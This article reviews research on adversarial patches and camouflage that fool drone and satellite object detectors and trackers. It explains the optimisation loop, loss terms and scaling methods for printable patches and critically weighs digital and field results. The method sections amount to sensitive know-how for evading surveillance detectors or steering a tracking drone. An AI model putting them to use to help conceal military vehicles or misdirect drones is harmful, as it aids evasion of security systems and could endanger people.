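# Adversarial patterns and camouflage against drone vision and remote-sensing recognition

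## How drones and overhead sensors recognise objects, and how a pattern can mislead them

An adversarial pattern is an image, a surface or an arrangement of objects that someone has optimised to make a machine-vision system err. It might hide a lorry from software that counts vehicles in aerial photographs, or lead a camera drone to fly at the person it is filming. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently found in 2013 how to compute such errors for image-recognition programs. Work on drones, aircraft and satellites came later. This work matters to anyone who relies on overhead images, including armed forces, police, rescue teams and town planners, and to the people in those images.

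The patterns take several physical forms. A patch is a flat pattern of limited size, placed on or near an object. Adversarial camouflage covers most of a vehicle's surface or a person's clothing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, also include optical attacks, in which someone shines a projector or laser at the object. Ambient light weakens these attacks, which limits their use outdoors by day.

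### From the camera to the flight command

Suppose a drone is following a cyclist. Its camera sits in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the view steady. Each frame can go first to a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and names them. A neural network is a program with a very large number of weights, which engineers adjust using example images until the outputs come out right. Speed matters on board, and *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a shift from slower two-stage detectors to one-stage designs such as the YOLO family. In many of these designs, each box has an objectness score, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4 removes the cyclist from the output, even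 though nothing blocks the camera's view of them.

Once the operator has picked the cyclist, the drone uses a tracker, a model that follows one chosen object from frame to frame. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The tracker stores a first picture of the target as a template and compares each new frame with it. It proposes several boxes, each with a centre, width, height and confidence, and selects the one with the highest confidence. A distance controller uses that box to move the drone, which turns, rolls or climbs to keep the box in the middle of the frame and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. The flight controller carries out these commands and keeps the aircraft stable.

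A drone that follows a cyclist by keeping the detection box at a constant size infers distance from that size alone. An object of width L at distance d appears fL/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If a pattern shrinks the box to half its proper width, the controller responds as if the cyclist were twice as far away, and the drone flies closer until the box regains its old size, at half the original distance. Because each movement changes the next image, the system is a closed loop, and the pattern has to keep working as the range shortens.

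Analysis of satellite and survey images usually ends with the detector's output, and no aircraft responds to it. The images are often huge, so analysts cut them into tiles before running the detector. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*.

### Where an attacker can intervene

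The scene is the easiest place for an attacker to interfere, because putting a printed sheet on a car roof requires no access to the drone or its software. This is a physical attack, which changes the scene before the image is captured. A digital attack changes the image data after capture, for instance on the link between drone and ground station. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists tampering with the video stream and inserting synthetic frames as possible attacks. Hartnett and colleagues consider most digital scenarios contrived, since an intruder inside the defender's network could do far more damage than altering some pixels would. They find the idea more plausible when one service collects the images and sends them to another for analysis, because an attacker could alter them in transit.

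Attackers can also target the sensor itself. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb a gimbal's gyroscope, which made the camera drift. This disrupted the tracker, which relies on targets moving smoothly between frames. In simulation, the tracker switched to the wrong object in 75.0 per cent of trials and lost its target in another 18.6 per cent. The most reliable version needs a device attached to the drone, so the attacker must get hold of the aircraft first.

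A test is digital if software pastes the patch into a stored photograph, even if the designer plans to print the patch later. Most of the evidence on aerial patches comes from digital tests, according to Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. These tests show what an attacker could achieve if the pattern reached the recognition software undistorted. In the field, printers shift colours, surfaces bend, shadows fall across the pattern, and the lens and sensor blur it. A designer can allow for some of this distortion when computing the pattern.

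### Why a network errs where a person does not

A digital image is a list of numbers, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave an early explanation of how small changes to these numbers can mislead a network. It starts from the simplest thing a network does, which is to multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by about ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total grows with n even though no single change exceeds ε. With ε = 8/255, a common limit in experiments on pictures of this size, the 3,072 changes together move the sum as far as switching 96 average inputs from black to white, yet the picture looks the same to a person.

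This arithmetic does not explain why the weights respond to patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training images contain "non-robust features", regularities that predict the right label but make no sense to people and can be disrupted by a slight change. On this account, the network has learned something true about its data, and the problem arises because people use different evidence.

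*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why small changes to a picture can mislead a network. Starting from random noise, the researchers searched for pictures that a network would assign to a class such as "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence, then estimated in how many independent directions those pictures vary. The estimate for a standard network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction, and a photograph of a lorry lies only a short step away from it. The network labelled 94.78 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but an attacker who could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range could make it mislabel any of them. Across 18 networks,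 those that resisted attack better had regions that extended in fewer directions, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that such changes also affect human perception, though an observer might well dismiss them as a flaw in the image. Salvatore and colleagues still judge that, after a decade of work, networks remain far less robust than human vision.

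The methods described so far make faint changes to every pixel, which nobody can do to a real landscape. A patch changes only the pixels in one region, but its designer can set them to any value. The result is often garish, so a human analyst notices it at once and still recognises the car underneath. The patch can still defeat the software, because the network's output may depend more on the patch than on everything around it.

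### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

The most common aim is to hide an object, so that the detector draws no box around it. This is hard because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the pattern has to suppress them all. An attacker may instead want to keep the box but change its label, so that the detector labels a military truck as a bus. NIST calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the detector gives, and untargeted if any wrong label will do; untargeted attacks are generally easier. An attacker may also want to create a decoy, a box where there is no object. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles, uses a similar scheme of hiding objects, creating them, and moving them in or out. An attacker may also want to move the drone itself, either by distorting the tracker's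 box, as with the cyclist, or by making the tracker follow someone else.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the aim. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. The attacker can then calculate how each change to the image will affect the output, which is the worst case for the defender. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Some black-box methods send the model many trial images and study the outputs, which is difficult when the model is on someone else's drone. The alternative is to optimise the pattern on a different model and hope that it also works on the real one. Researchers call this transfer, but they also use that word for the step from stored images to the physical world.

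The white-box assumption is more plausible for consumer drones than for military ones because, as Xie and colleagues point out, an attacker can buy the same drone model and reverse-engineer it.

### Counting successes

Suppose an aerial survey covers 100 vehicles. Without any pattern, the detector finds 90. With a pattern on every vehicle, it finds 60 of those 90 and still misses the ten it missed before.

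The attack success rate is the share of initially correct cases in which the pattern causes the intended error. Here that is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. It excludes the ten vehicles that the detector missed without the pattern. The miss rate is the share of all vehicles that the detector fails to find, and it rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent includes those ten vehicles, so quoting it alone would overstate the pattern's effect.

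Average precision also accounts for false alarms. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. As the confidence threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. If the detector in the example never draws a false box and finds no vehicles beyond these at any threshold, its average precision falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Most papers report mAP, the mean of average precision over all object classes.

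These measures can give conflicting results. Average precision depends on how the boxes are ranked by score. If a pattern lowers every vehicle's score from 0.9 to 0.4, a system with a threshold of 0.5 will miss them all, but average precision will not change if the false boxes score below 0.4.

None of these numbers means much without a size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same place. Any board on a car roof covers part of the car. If a plain board hid 12 of the 90 vehicles, the optimised content would account for only 18 of the 30 successes, or 20 per cent of the vehicles. The effect of a patch without optimised content can be large. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a roof patch digitally inserted into stored images cut the detector's mAP from 56.22 to 5.98 per cent. A random patch cut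 it to 20.01 per cent, nearly three quarters of the same fall. Measured by average objectness score, the random patch was only 40 per cent as effective as the optimised one. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised content causes most of the damage. Their objectness figures support that, but their mAP figures for the roof patch do not.

### What sets the overhead view apart

Objects look small from above. Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. It was 30 centimetres in the satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used to train one of their detectors. At that resolution, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide occupies about 15 by 6 pixels, and a one-metre patch on its roof is about three pixels across, too few to show fine detail. Drones fly lower, but their height keeps changing. In simulated drone images by Shrestha and colleagues, the typical vehicle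 covered 5,455 pixels from 20 metres up and 694 from 60 metres. In VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone images, object sizes range from about 4 pixels for distant pedestrians to over 400 for nearby buses, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026).

The viewing angle also varies. Researchers measure it as the nadir angle, which is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down. At 70 degrees, a flat roof and any patch lying on it shrink to about a third of their full depth in the image. Haze, cloud, turbulent air and camera movement also blur the picture. Some images in *DOTA* (2017), a collection of labelled aerial images, contain more than 1,000 objects, too many for a single patch to affect.

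These conditions hurt the detector too. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, report that one leading detector lost half its accuracy between ground-level photographs and VisDrone. When Woo and Lee added artificial weather to their images, mAP fell from 56.22 to 34.15 per cent with no pattern present. So the overhead view weakens the pattern and the system it is meant to fool, and it is hard to say in advance which suffers more. (Imaging radar works from echoes and has its own difficulties.)

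### Does laboratory success carry over to the field?

Few researchers doubt that adversarial patterns work on stored images, but they disagree about whether printed ones work against a flying camera. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet, and found their printed patches "entirely ineffective". They concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated, but warned that they had explored only a few of the possible conditions. Other field tests did find an effect. According to a summary by Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues put printed patches on and around cars and reported that the attack still worked. Woo and Lee found that printed roof patches, filmed from about 40 metres, cut the average objectness score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level.

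These teams used different heights, detectors and measures, so their results conflict less directly than their conclusions do. The sceptics want evidence that a printed pattern works across changing heights and angles, works against a model its designer has never examined, and does better than a tarpaulin. Those who take the threat seriously can answer that an attacker may need only one success, at a place of their choosing, and that a drone following somebody at 20 metres captures a pattern in far more detail than a satellite does.

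## How an adversarial pattern is computed for print

Researchers compute adversarial patterns in much the same way whether or not they believe that printed patterns work against aerial cameras. They start with a patch of random colours and run a program that makes thousands of small changes to it, each intended to make a detector slightly less accurate. The program must calculate how every colour in the patch affects the detector's output, so the designer needs white-box access to the target model or to a stand-in for it.

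### The loop

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure for overhead images in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They wanted to hide cars from YOLOv3, a one-stage detector they had retrained on overhead pictures. They first photographed the two places where they planned to test their patterns: a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, and a car park seen from a drone 60 metres up. They ran the detector on these photographs to locate the cars and removed false detections by hand. This gave them 780 training images of the street and 500 of the car park.

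The program then repeats five steps:

1. It pastes the current pattern into a training image, on or around each car, using the detector's boxes as a guide.
2. It varies the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random and adds noise, to imitate what a camera might record.
3. It runs the detector on the altered image. YOLOv3 lays three grids over the image, from coarse to fine, and proposes three boxes in every cell, each with an objectness score.
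4. It computes the loss, a single number that falls as the pattern gets better.
5. It works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each of the pattern's colour values, moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with the new pattern.

The last step would be very slow by trial and error. Du and colleagues' roof pattern measured 200 by 160 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 96,000 values in total. Testing them one at a time would take 96,000 runs of the detector for a single adjustment of the pattern. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, finds the slope for every value in one backward pass through the network. The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. If the slope for one pixel's red value is 0.2, raising that value by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.002, so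 the program lowers the value a little instead. The program changes only the pattern and keeps the detector's weights fixed.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, point out that this works only if the program can calculate slopes through every operation between the pattern and the loss. It cannot do so through a real printer and camera, so the designer has to imitate them with formulas inside the loop and can only test a real print afterwards.

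Woo and Lee adopted this procedure five years after Du and colleagues. In their table of field results, they cite Du and colleagues and repeat all eleven of their values. Both papers therefore report the same experiment with printed roof patterns filmed from about 40 metres, and the second paper does not confirm the first.

### What the loss rewards

Both papers minimise the same quantity, with the same weights:

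loss = highest objectness score + 0.01 × non-printability score + 2.5 × total variation

The first term measures how well the pattern hides the cars, using the highest detection score in the image. If that score is below the detector's threshold, no boxes remain. Each adjustment targets the box with the highest score, so once that score falls below another box's, the next adjustment targets that other box. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) instead uses the mean score of the detected objects, which spreads the adjustments across all of them, but one object can still score above the threshold when the mean is low.

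Lowering the objectness score can work better than lowering the score for a label such as "car". Thys and colleagues tested both approaches on photographs of pedestrians. They pasted patterns over people the detector had already found and counted how many it still found. It found 87 per cent with a patch of random noise, 78 per cent with a pattern designed to lower the score for "person", and 26 per cent with one designed to lower objectness. Lowering the label score tends to make the detector switch to another label and keep the box. One pattern, which targeted both scores together, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

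The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It comes from work on face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, who printed a palette of colours, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to a list of 30. In the version that Thys and Du use, the program measures the distance from each pixel's colour p to the nearest colour c on the list, and adds up these distances over the whole pattern:

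non-printability = Σ min |p − c|

A pixel adds nothing to the term if its colour is on the list of printable colours, but a vivid green with no close match adds a lot. Sharif and colleagues had good reason to worry about printing, because one of their digital attacks altered the pixels of a face by only 1.7 units on average, while printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units. The term is unnecessary for patterns that aren't printed, and *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), which describes patterns shown on a screen, leaves it out. The term's usefulness also depends on the list of colours, and Shrestha and colleagues object that most studies use a generic list when they could measure their own printer.

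Total variation measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next. For a pixel in row i and column j, the program compares its value with those of two neighbours, and then adds up the results:

total variation = Σ √[(p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²]

A plain sheet scores zero, while a chessboard with squares one pixel wide scores very high. Sharif and colleagues included this term because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. They also wanted their patterns to look natural, and natural images mostly change colour gradually.

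Two patterns with invented scores show how the terms trade off:

| Pattern | Highest objectness | 0.01 × non-printability | 2.5 × total variation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 | 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 | 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.76 |

The optimiser prefers A, although B hides the object better in the stored image. B's lower objectness is worth 0.10, but its rougher texture costs an extra 0.25. If the designer cut the weight on total variation from 2.5 to below 0.8, the optimiser would choose B. With a detection threshold of 0.5, choosing A costs the attacker nothing in the stored image, because both patterns already score below it. (The weights don't mean that smoothness matters 250 times as much as printability, since the two scores run on different scales.)

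Woo and Lee tested the effect of the smoothness weight on strips pasted around cars. Strips made with a weight of 2.5 cut objectness scores by 79 per cent on average, but those made with a weight of 40 cut them by only 47 per cent, because the penalty had smoothed the pattern into a nearly uniform colour.

With the penalty's weight set to zero, the cut was surprisingly small, at just 33 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern without the penalty lacks the regular structure it needs in the physical world, but these tests were entirely digital. In principle, removing the penalty should let the program find a pattern that hides cars at least as well. It found a much worse one, so smoothness seems to help the search as well as the print. The result suggests that the search got stuck without the penalty, or that the pattern fitted the training images too closely to work on new ones.

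The nearly uniform strips reduced objectness by 47 per cent, while strips of random colours in the same place reduced it by only 21 per cent. Random colours may therefore be too weak a control, and a plain strip would be a better test of what the optimised content adds.

### Averaging over many views

A pattern computed for one exact view can fail when the camera turns slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by minimising the average loss over a whole range of views, a method they called expectation over transformation. For a pattern that hides objects, it looks like this:

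P* = arg min over P of E[ L(A(P, x, t)) ], with x drawn from X and t drawn from T

Here P is the pattern and x is one of the training images X. The letter t stands for one random combination of scale, rotation, brightness and position, drawn from the designer's chosen range T. A pastes the transformed pattern into the image, L is the loss, and E is the average over all the draws. P* is the pattern with the lowest average loss. The program cannot average over every possible combination, so it draws new ones on each pass, as in the second step of the loop. Over thousands of passes, this favours changes that help in most views.

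Athalye and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 photographs and an image classifier, a model that gives a whole picture one label. They picked a random wrong label for each photograph, and the classifier chose that label in an average of 96.4 per cent of simulated views. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make the classifier label it a rifle. For solid objects, the transformation includes rendering the surface in three dimensions. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. The photographs varied widely in angle, but the researchers took them while walking around the object, which is very different from filming a car from the air.

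A pattern might work outside the simulated range, but the optimisation gives no reason to expect it to. Athalye and colleagues varied the scale of flat images from 0.9 to 1.4, so the largest version was 1.56 times the size of the smallest. For a drone camera pointing straight down, climbing from 20 to 31 metres shrinks the pattern by about the same factor. At 60 metres, the pattern would appear about half as large as the smallest version used in the optimisation.

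The designer can also leave out a whole type of variation. Thys and colleagues always pasted their pattern in the same place relative to the person, and once it was printed, holding it in the right place seemed quite important. Woo and Lee acknowledge that they did not simulate moving shadows, or trees and buildings that cover part of the pattern.

Even within the range, a pattern with a good average can fail completely in one view. Suppose one pattern lowers objectness to 0.1 in nine views but leaves it at 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of 0.18, while a second pattern scores 0.25 in all ten. The optimiser selects the first because its average is lower. With a detection threshold of 0.5, however, the first pattern fails to hide the car in the tenth view, while the second hides it in all ten.

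Simulating a wider range of transformations makes the pattern harder to compute. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the image, and that for some ranges no solution exists. For example, no pattern could work if the transformation replaced every pixel with a random value.

Du and colleagues ran a more realistic test by adding simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of season to the loop. This made their roof pattern for the side street weaker. It cut objectness by 60 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without the weather. The pattern was weaker even on test images with simulated weather, at 56 against 62 per cent. Woo and Lee repeated the comparison and also concluded that weather does not help. Their objectness figures support this, but by mAP the weather did help the attack. In all six of their comparisons, the pattern computed with weather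 left the detector with a lower mAP, for example 4.10 per cent against 5.98 for the roof pattern.

### Where the parts came from

The method grew out of attacks on other systems at much shorter range. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames, for about 22 cents a pair, to fool face recognition. When three of the researchers wore them, the software failed to recognise the wearers in at least 80 per cent of the images, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the two networks. The team tested the frames under easy conditions, in a room with no outside windows and at a fixed distance from the camera. As well as using the printability and smoothness terms, they computed each pattern from a set of photographs of the wearer and shifted and turned the frames slightly on each pass, which was an early, narrow form of averaging over views.

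Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They applied Athalye's averaging across images, positions and transformations so that one sticker would work in any scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. The classifier gave each image only one label, so the patch just had to be the most striking thing in view. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label such a patch as a toaster and to find the other objects as usual.

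Attacking a detector therefore required a different loss function, and two groups proposed one in 2019. One of them, Thys and colleagues, minimised the detector's objectness score, using a patch about 40 centimetres across that a person holds in front of their body. Du and colleagues later adapted this method for aerial images.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, computed a patch to raise the loss that a detector is trained to lower, which measures how far its boxes, scores and labels are from the right answers. They included no printability or smoothness term and only required every colour value to stay within the valid range. The patch did not have to touch the objects it hid. Pasted at random places in a large set of photographs, it cut YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 per cent. A version on ordinary printer paper also worked in front of a webcam,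 though less well on objects further away. Hartnett and colleagues expected the patches they took to the desert to have a similar effect, with many false boxes inside the patch and missed objects around it.

### Why one pattern for many scenes is harder to find

Suppose that darkening one pixel of a pattern lowers the objectness score by 0.03 in a photograph of a white van on tarmac, but raises it by 0.02 in a photograph of a black car on gravel. Optimising the pattern for both photographs instead of the van alone reduces the gain from 0.03 to an average of 0.005. Across hundreds of images, many such effects nearly cancel out, so the program can only make progress with changes that help in most of them. It can no longer rely on features peculiar to one picture, such as a shadow that already makes the van hard to recognise.

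The same point holds in general. If the designer could compute a separate best pattern for every image, the average loss would be at most as high as with the best shared pattern:

E[ min over P of L(P, x) ] ≤ min over P of E[ L(P, x) ]

The two sides are equal only if one pattern is the best choice for practically every image. The inequality doesn't determine how big the gap is, but Shrestha and colleagues measured a large one in simulated aerial images.

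Earlier evidence also supports this, but it mixes several causes. Brown and colleagues note that their patch had to be far larger than an attack on one image requires, and cite a study in which changing a single pixel fooled a classifier on most small pictures. But the single-pixel attack could produce any wrong label, while the patch had to produce a particular one and work on models the designer had not examined. Lee and Kolter's patch reduced mAP to 0.25 per cent when it stayed in one corner at a fixed size, and to 13.8 per cent when its position, size and angle varied. In the first test, however, they also let the patch take colour values that no real image can contain, so the difference isn't due to the variation alone.

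A pattern that works across many scenes may still fail when the viewing angle changes. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that changes designed to fool a classifier on any image could fail when the image was transformed. The designer therefore has to average over scenes and views together, which is why the formula includes both x and t.

An attacker can seldom tailor the pattern to one image, because the image does not exist until the drone or satellite takes it. But the attacker can narrow the range of scenes used to compute the pattern. Thys and colleagues suggest using footage from the site of the planned attack, which they expect to work better than a general collection of photographs. Du and colleagues computed separate patterns for the street and the car park, then tested each one where they had collected its training images. Their results show how well a pattern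 can work in the place it was made for, which would suit someone hiding a parked car. They are much weaker evidence about a pattern on the roof of a lorry that drives through places its designer has never photographed.

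## The case that printed patterns can hide objects from the air

Armies have long used nets to hide vehicles and aircraft from people studying photographs. Drones now record more footage than people can watch, so detection software can search it first and pass on only what it finds. An analyst may never look at an aircraft that the software missed. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) therefore concluded in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* that hiding an aircraft from the software could be enough. Nets are slow to spread over something as large as an aircraft and may leave its outline visible, whereas a patch might need to cover only a small part of it.

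Two claims about detectors support this view. The first is that detectors rely heavily on a few pixels to recognize an object from above, so a small pattern can outweigh those pixels. The second is that detectors also use the ground around the object, so a pattern may work without touching the object.

### Small patches on large aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues tested the idea on stored images, using a YOLOv2 detector whose internals they knew. It had been trained on the DOTA collection of aerial images. They computed each patch on 2,200 image tiles that showed aircraft, then pasted it onto the aircraft in 850 others. They counted all the detector's findings in the unaltered tiles as correct, so average precision started at 100 per cent.

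The larger of the two main patches was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the aircraft's box, so it covered 4 per cent of the box. It cut average precision to 5.6 per cent. A patch of random colours in the same place cut it to 52.3 per cent, so covering that area with random colours removed nearly half of the detector's performance. This supports the claim that a few pixels matter a great deal, but it also means that less of the drop can be attributed to the optimised pattern.

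The smaller patch is a better test of whether the pattern itself has an effect. It covered 1 per cent of the box, and random colours at that size had little effect, leaving average precision at 94.0 per cent. The optimised pattern reduced it to 37.8 per cent. On an airliner with a box 40 metres across, the smaller patch would be four metres wide and the larger one eight.

The other variants did less well. A small patch with muted colours, meant to be harder to notice, had a much weaker effect, and splitting the small patch into two brought no improvement. Shrinking the larger pattern to the size of the smaller one lowered average precision by 23.6 points compared with random colours, whereas a pattern computed for that size had lowered it by 56.2 points.

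The team also tried laying the larger patch next to the aircraft, without covering any part of it. This had a modest effect, with average precision falling to 83.3 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for random colours. The team had not yet printed any of the patterns, but they expected a real patch to work about as well, because printed patches had already hidden people from detectors at close range.

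### Printed sheets on real cars

Du and colleagues tested the idea outdoors on three full-size cars, one grey, one white and one blue. They targeted the YOLOv3 detector they had retrained themselves, so they knew it completely. They argue that a real attacker might gain the same knowledge by recognising a detector as open-source software or by reverse-engineering it.

They tried two designs. One was a paper sheet on the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car. The strips don't require modifying the car, because the driver can park inside the pattern.

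In stored images of the side street, the strips cut the average objectness score by 81 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the roof sheet. Random colours cut it by 22 and 29 per cent respectively. In the car park, where the cars stood too close together for strips, the roof pattern cut the score by 88 per cent and random colours cut it by 51 per cent.

The team then printed the patterns and filmed the cars from the tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from the drone at 60 metres. They recorded 5,783 frames with the patterns in place and 1,568 without. The table gives their main measure, the average objectness score with the pattern as a percentage of the average score without it. A lower number means a stronger attack.

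| Car and pattern | Street, parked in sun | Street, parked in shade | Street, moving | Car park, parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof | 25 | 26 | 34 | 51 (sun) |
| White, roof | 29 | 20 | 29 | 75 (sun) |
| Blue, roof | – | – | – | 21 (shade) |
| Grey, ground strips | 43 | – | – | – |
| White, ground strips | 75 | – | – | – |

Every pattern lowered the score. The paper's text gives the largest reduction as 85 per cent, but the largest in its table is 80 per cent, for the white car in the shade. A car that normally scores 0.9 drops below a threshold of 0.5 if a pattern cuts its score to less than 56 per cent of normal, and nine of the eleven average ratios are that low. The other two, both for the white car, would leave it with a score of about 0.67, so the detector would usually still find it.

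Outdoors, the order reversed, and the roof sheet did better than the strips on both cars. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors on the ground can make them less effective.

In the outdoor test, Du and colleagues did not film a plain or random sheet on a car roof as a control, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from covering part of the car. Their digital results suggest that the share could be large. Random colours achieved 41 per cent of the roof pattern's effect in the side street and 58 per cent in the car park. The thousands of frames are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they show the same three cars at two sites. The cost of the tests, which needed approval from the aviation authority, kept the team from trying every combination of car, light and movement.

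Even so, this is direct evidence that a paper sheet can greatly reduce a detector's confidence in a real car seen from above. The desert test that found printed patches useless took place mostly at about 120 metres, twice the height of Du and colleagues' drone, so a supporter of this view can accept both results.

### Patches that follow the size of the target

Aircraft in overhead images vary greatly in size because the aircraft themselves differ and the camera's height changes. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters (2025)*, which reports tests with patterns on screens and cardboard cut-outs of people, describes this as a neglected problem. When a pattern appears smaller, the camera blends neighbouring colours and some of the detail that misleads the detector disappears.

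*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* describes a method, AP-PA, that deals with this during optimisation. The program measures the box around each aircraft and resizes the patch to cover a fixed share of it. If the box is w pixels wide and h pixels high, and the chosen share is r, the side of the square patch is

side = √(r × w × h)

If the patch's area is set to 5 per cent of the box around the aircraft, a box of 100 by 80 pixels gives a patch 20 pixels across, and a box of 50 by 40 pixels gives one 10 pixels across. The optimiser therefore works on the same pattern at many sizes. For a patch beside the aircraft, the program also scales the distance between the two.

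The researchers tested the method digitally on aircraft, using ten detectors trained on DOTA and again counting the detections in unaltered images as 100 per cent. The optimised patch lowered average precision by up to 87.86 points more than random noise did when they knew the detector, and by up to 85.48 points more when they did not. Both headline figures come from YOLOv2, the easiest of the ten to fool. Newer detectors were much harder to fool. With a patch on the aircraft, made for the detector under attack, the five versions of YOLOv5 kept between 64 and 84 per cent of their average precision. Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture from the YOLO family, kept 74 per cent, compared with 89 per cent under random noise.

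In seven of the ten detectors, a patch beside the aircraft reduced detection more than one on top of it. For the smallest version of YOLOv5, average precision was 84 per cent with the patch on the aircraft and 39 per cent with the patch next to it. This is hard to explain unless the detector uses the surroundings to recognise the aircraft. The study has no random-pattern control for patches beside the aircraft, on the grounds that they cover none of it. Adhikari and colleagues' result supports that reasoning, since random colours beside an aircraft lowered their detector's score by only one point. But Du and colleagues' random strips lowered objectness by 22 per cent, so leaving out the control isn't entirely safe.

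The physical evidence for AP-PA is limited. The researchers photographed printed patches and pasted those photographs into an aerial image, which tests the printer and camera but not the view from the air. They then photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances. The detector missed some of the targets, but the paper gives examples without an overall success rate.

In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a single patch to work across a continuous range of sizes. They designed it for YOLO detectors that start from preset box shapes and adjust them to fit the object. On MAR20, a collection of aerial images of military aircraft, they report a high success rate against YOLOv3 and two versions of YOLOv5, and better results than earlier methods. This extends the case for scale-adaptive patches to a second collection of aircraft, but because the tests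 used stored images, they do not settle whether a printed patch would work.

*Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* comes closer to flight conditions. Its images come from a small consumer drone at heights from 25 to 120 metres, and the program resizes the patch according to the height recorded for each image. The study includes physical attacks, but it compares its method with earlier ones digitally, with YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as the target detectors.

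Drone footage is a harder test than satellite images because the camera's angle and distance vary more. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas pasted patches onto cars, lorries, buses and people in the VisDrone images. Against a small version of YOLOv5 that they knew completely, the optimised patch cut mAP from 0.66 to 0.11. A patch of random colours cut it to 0.40, almost half the drop. Optimisation mattered most for people, where average precision was 0.53 with random colours and 0.03 with the optimised patch. For lorries, the figures were 0.14 and 0.03, so nearly any patch would have worked.

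The three researchers tried to lower each object's confidence score below the detector's threshold. They report success rates of up to 80 per cent against a known detector and up to 78 per cent against one with a different architecture, for example when they moved a patch from the small version of YOLOv5 to the large one. Those two versions are closely related, so this is an easy test of transfer.

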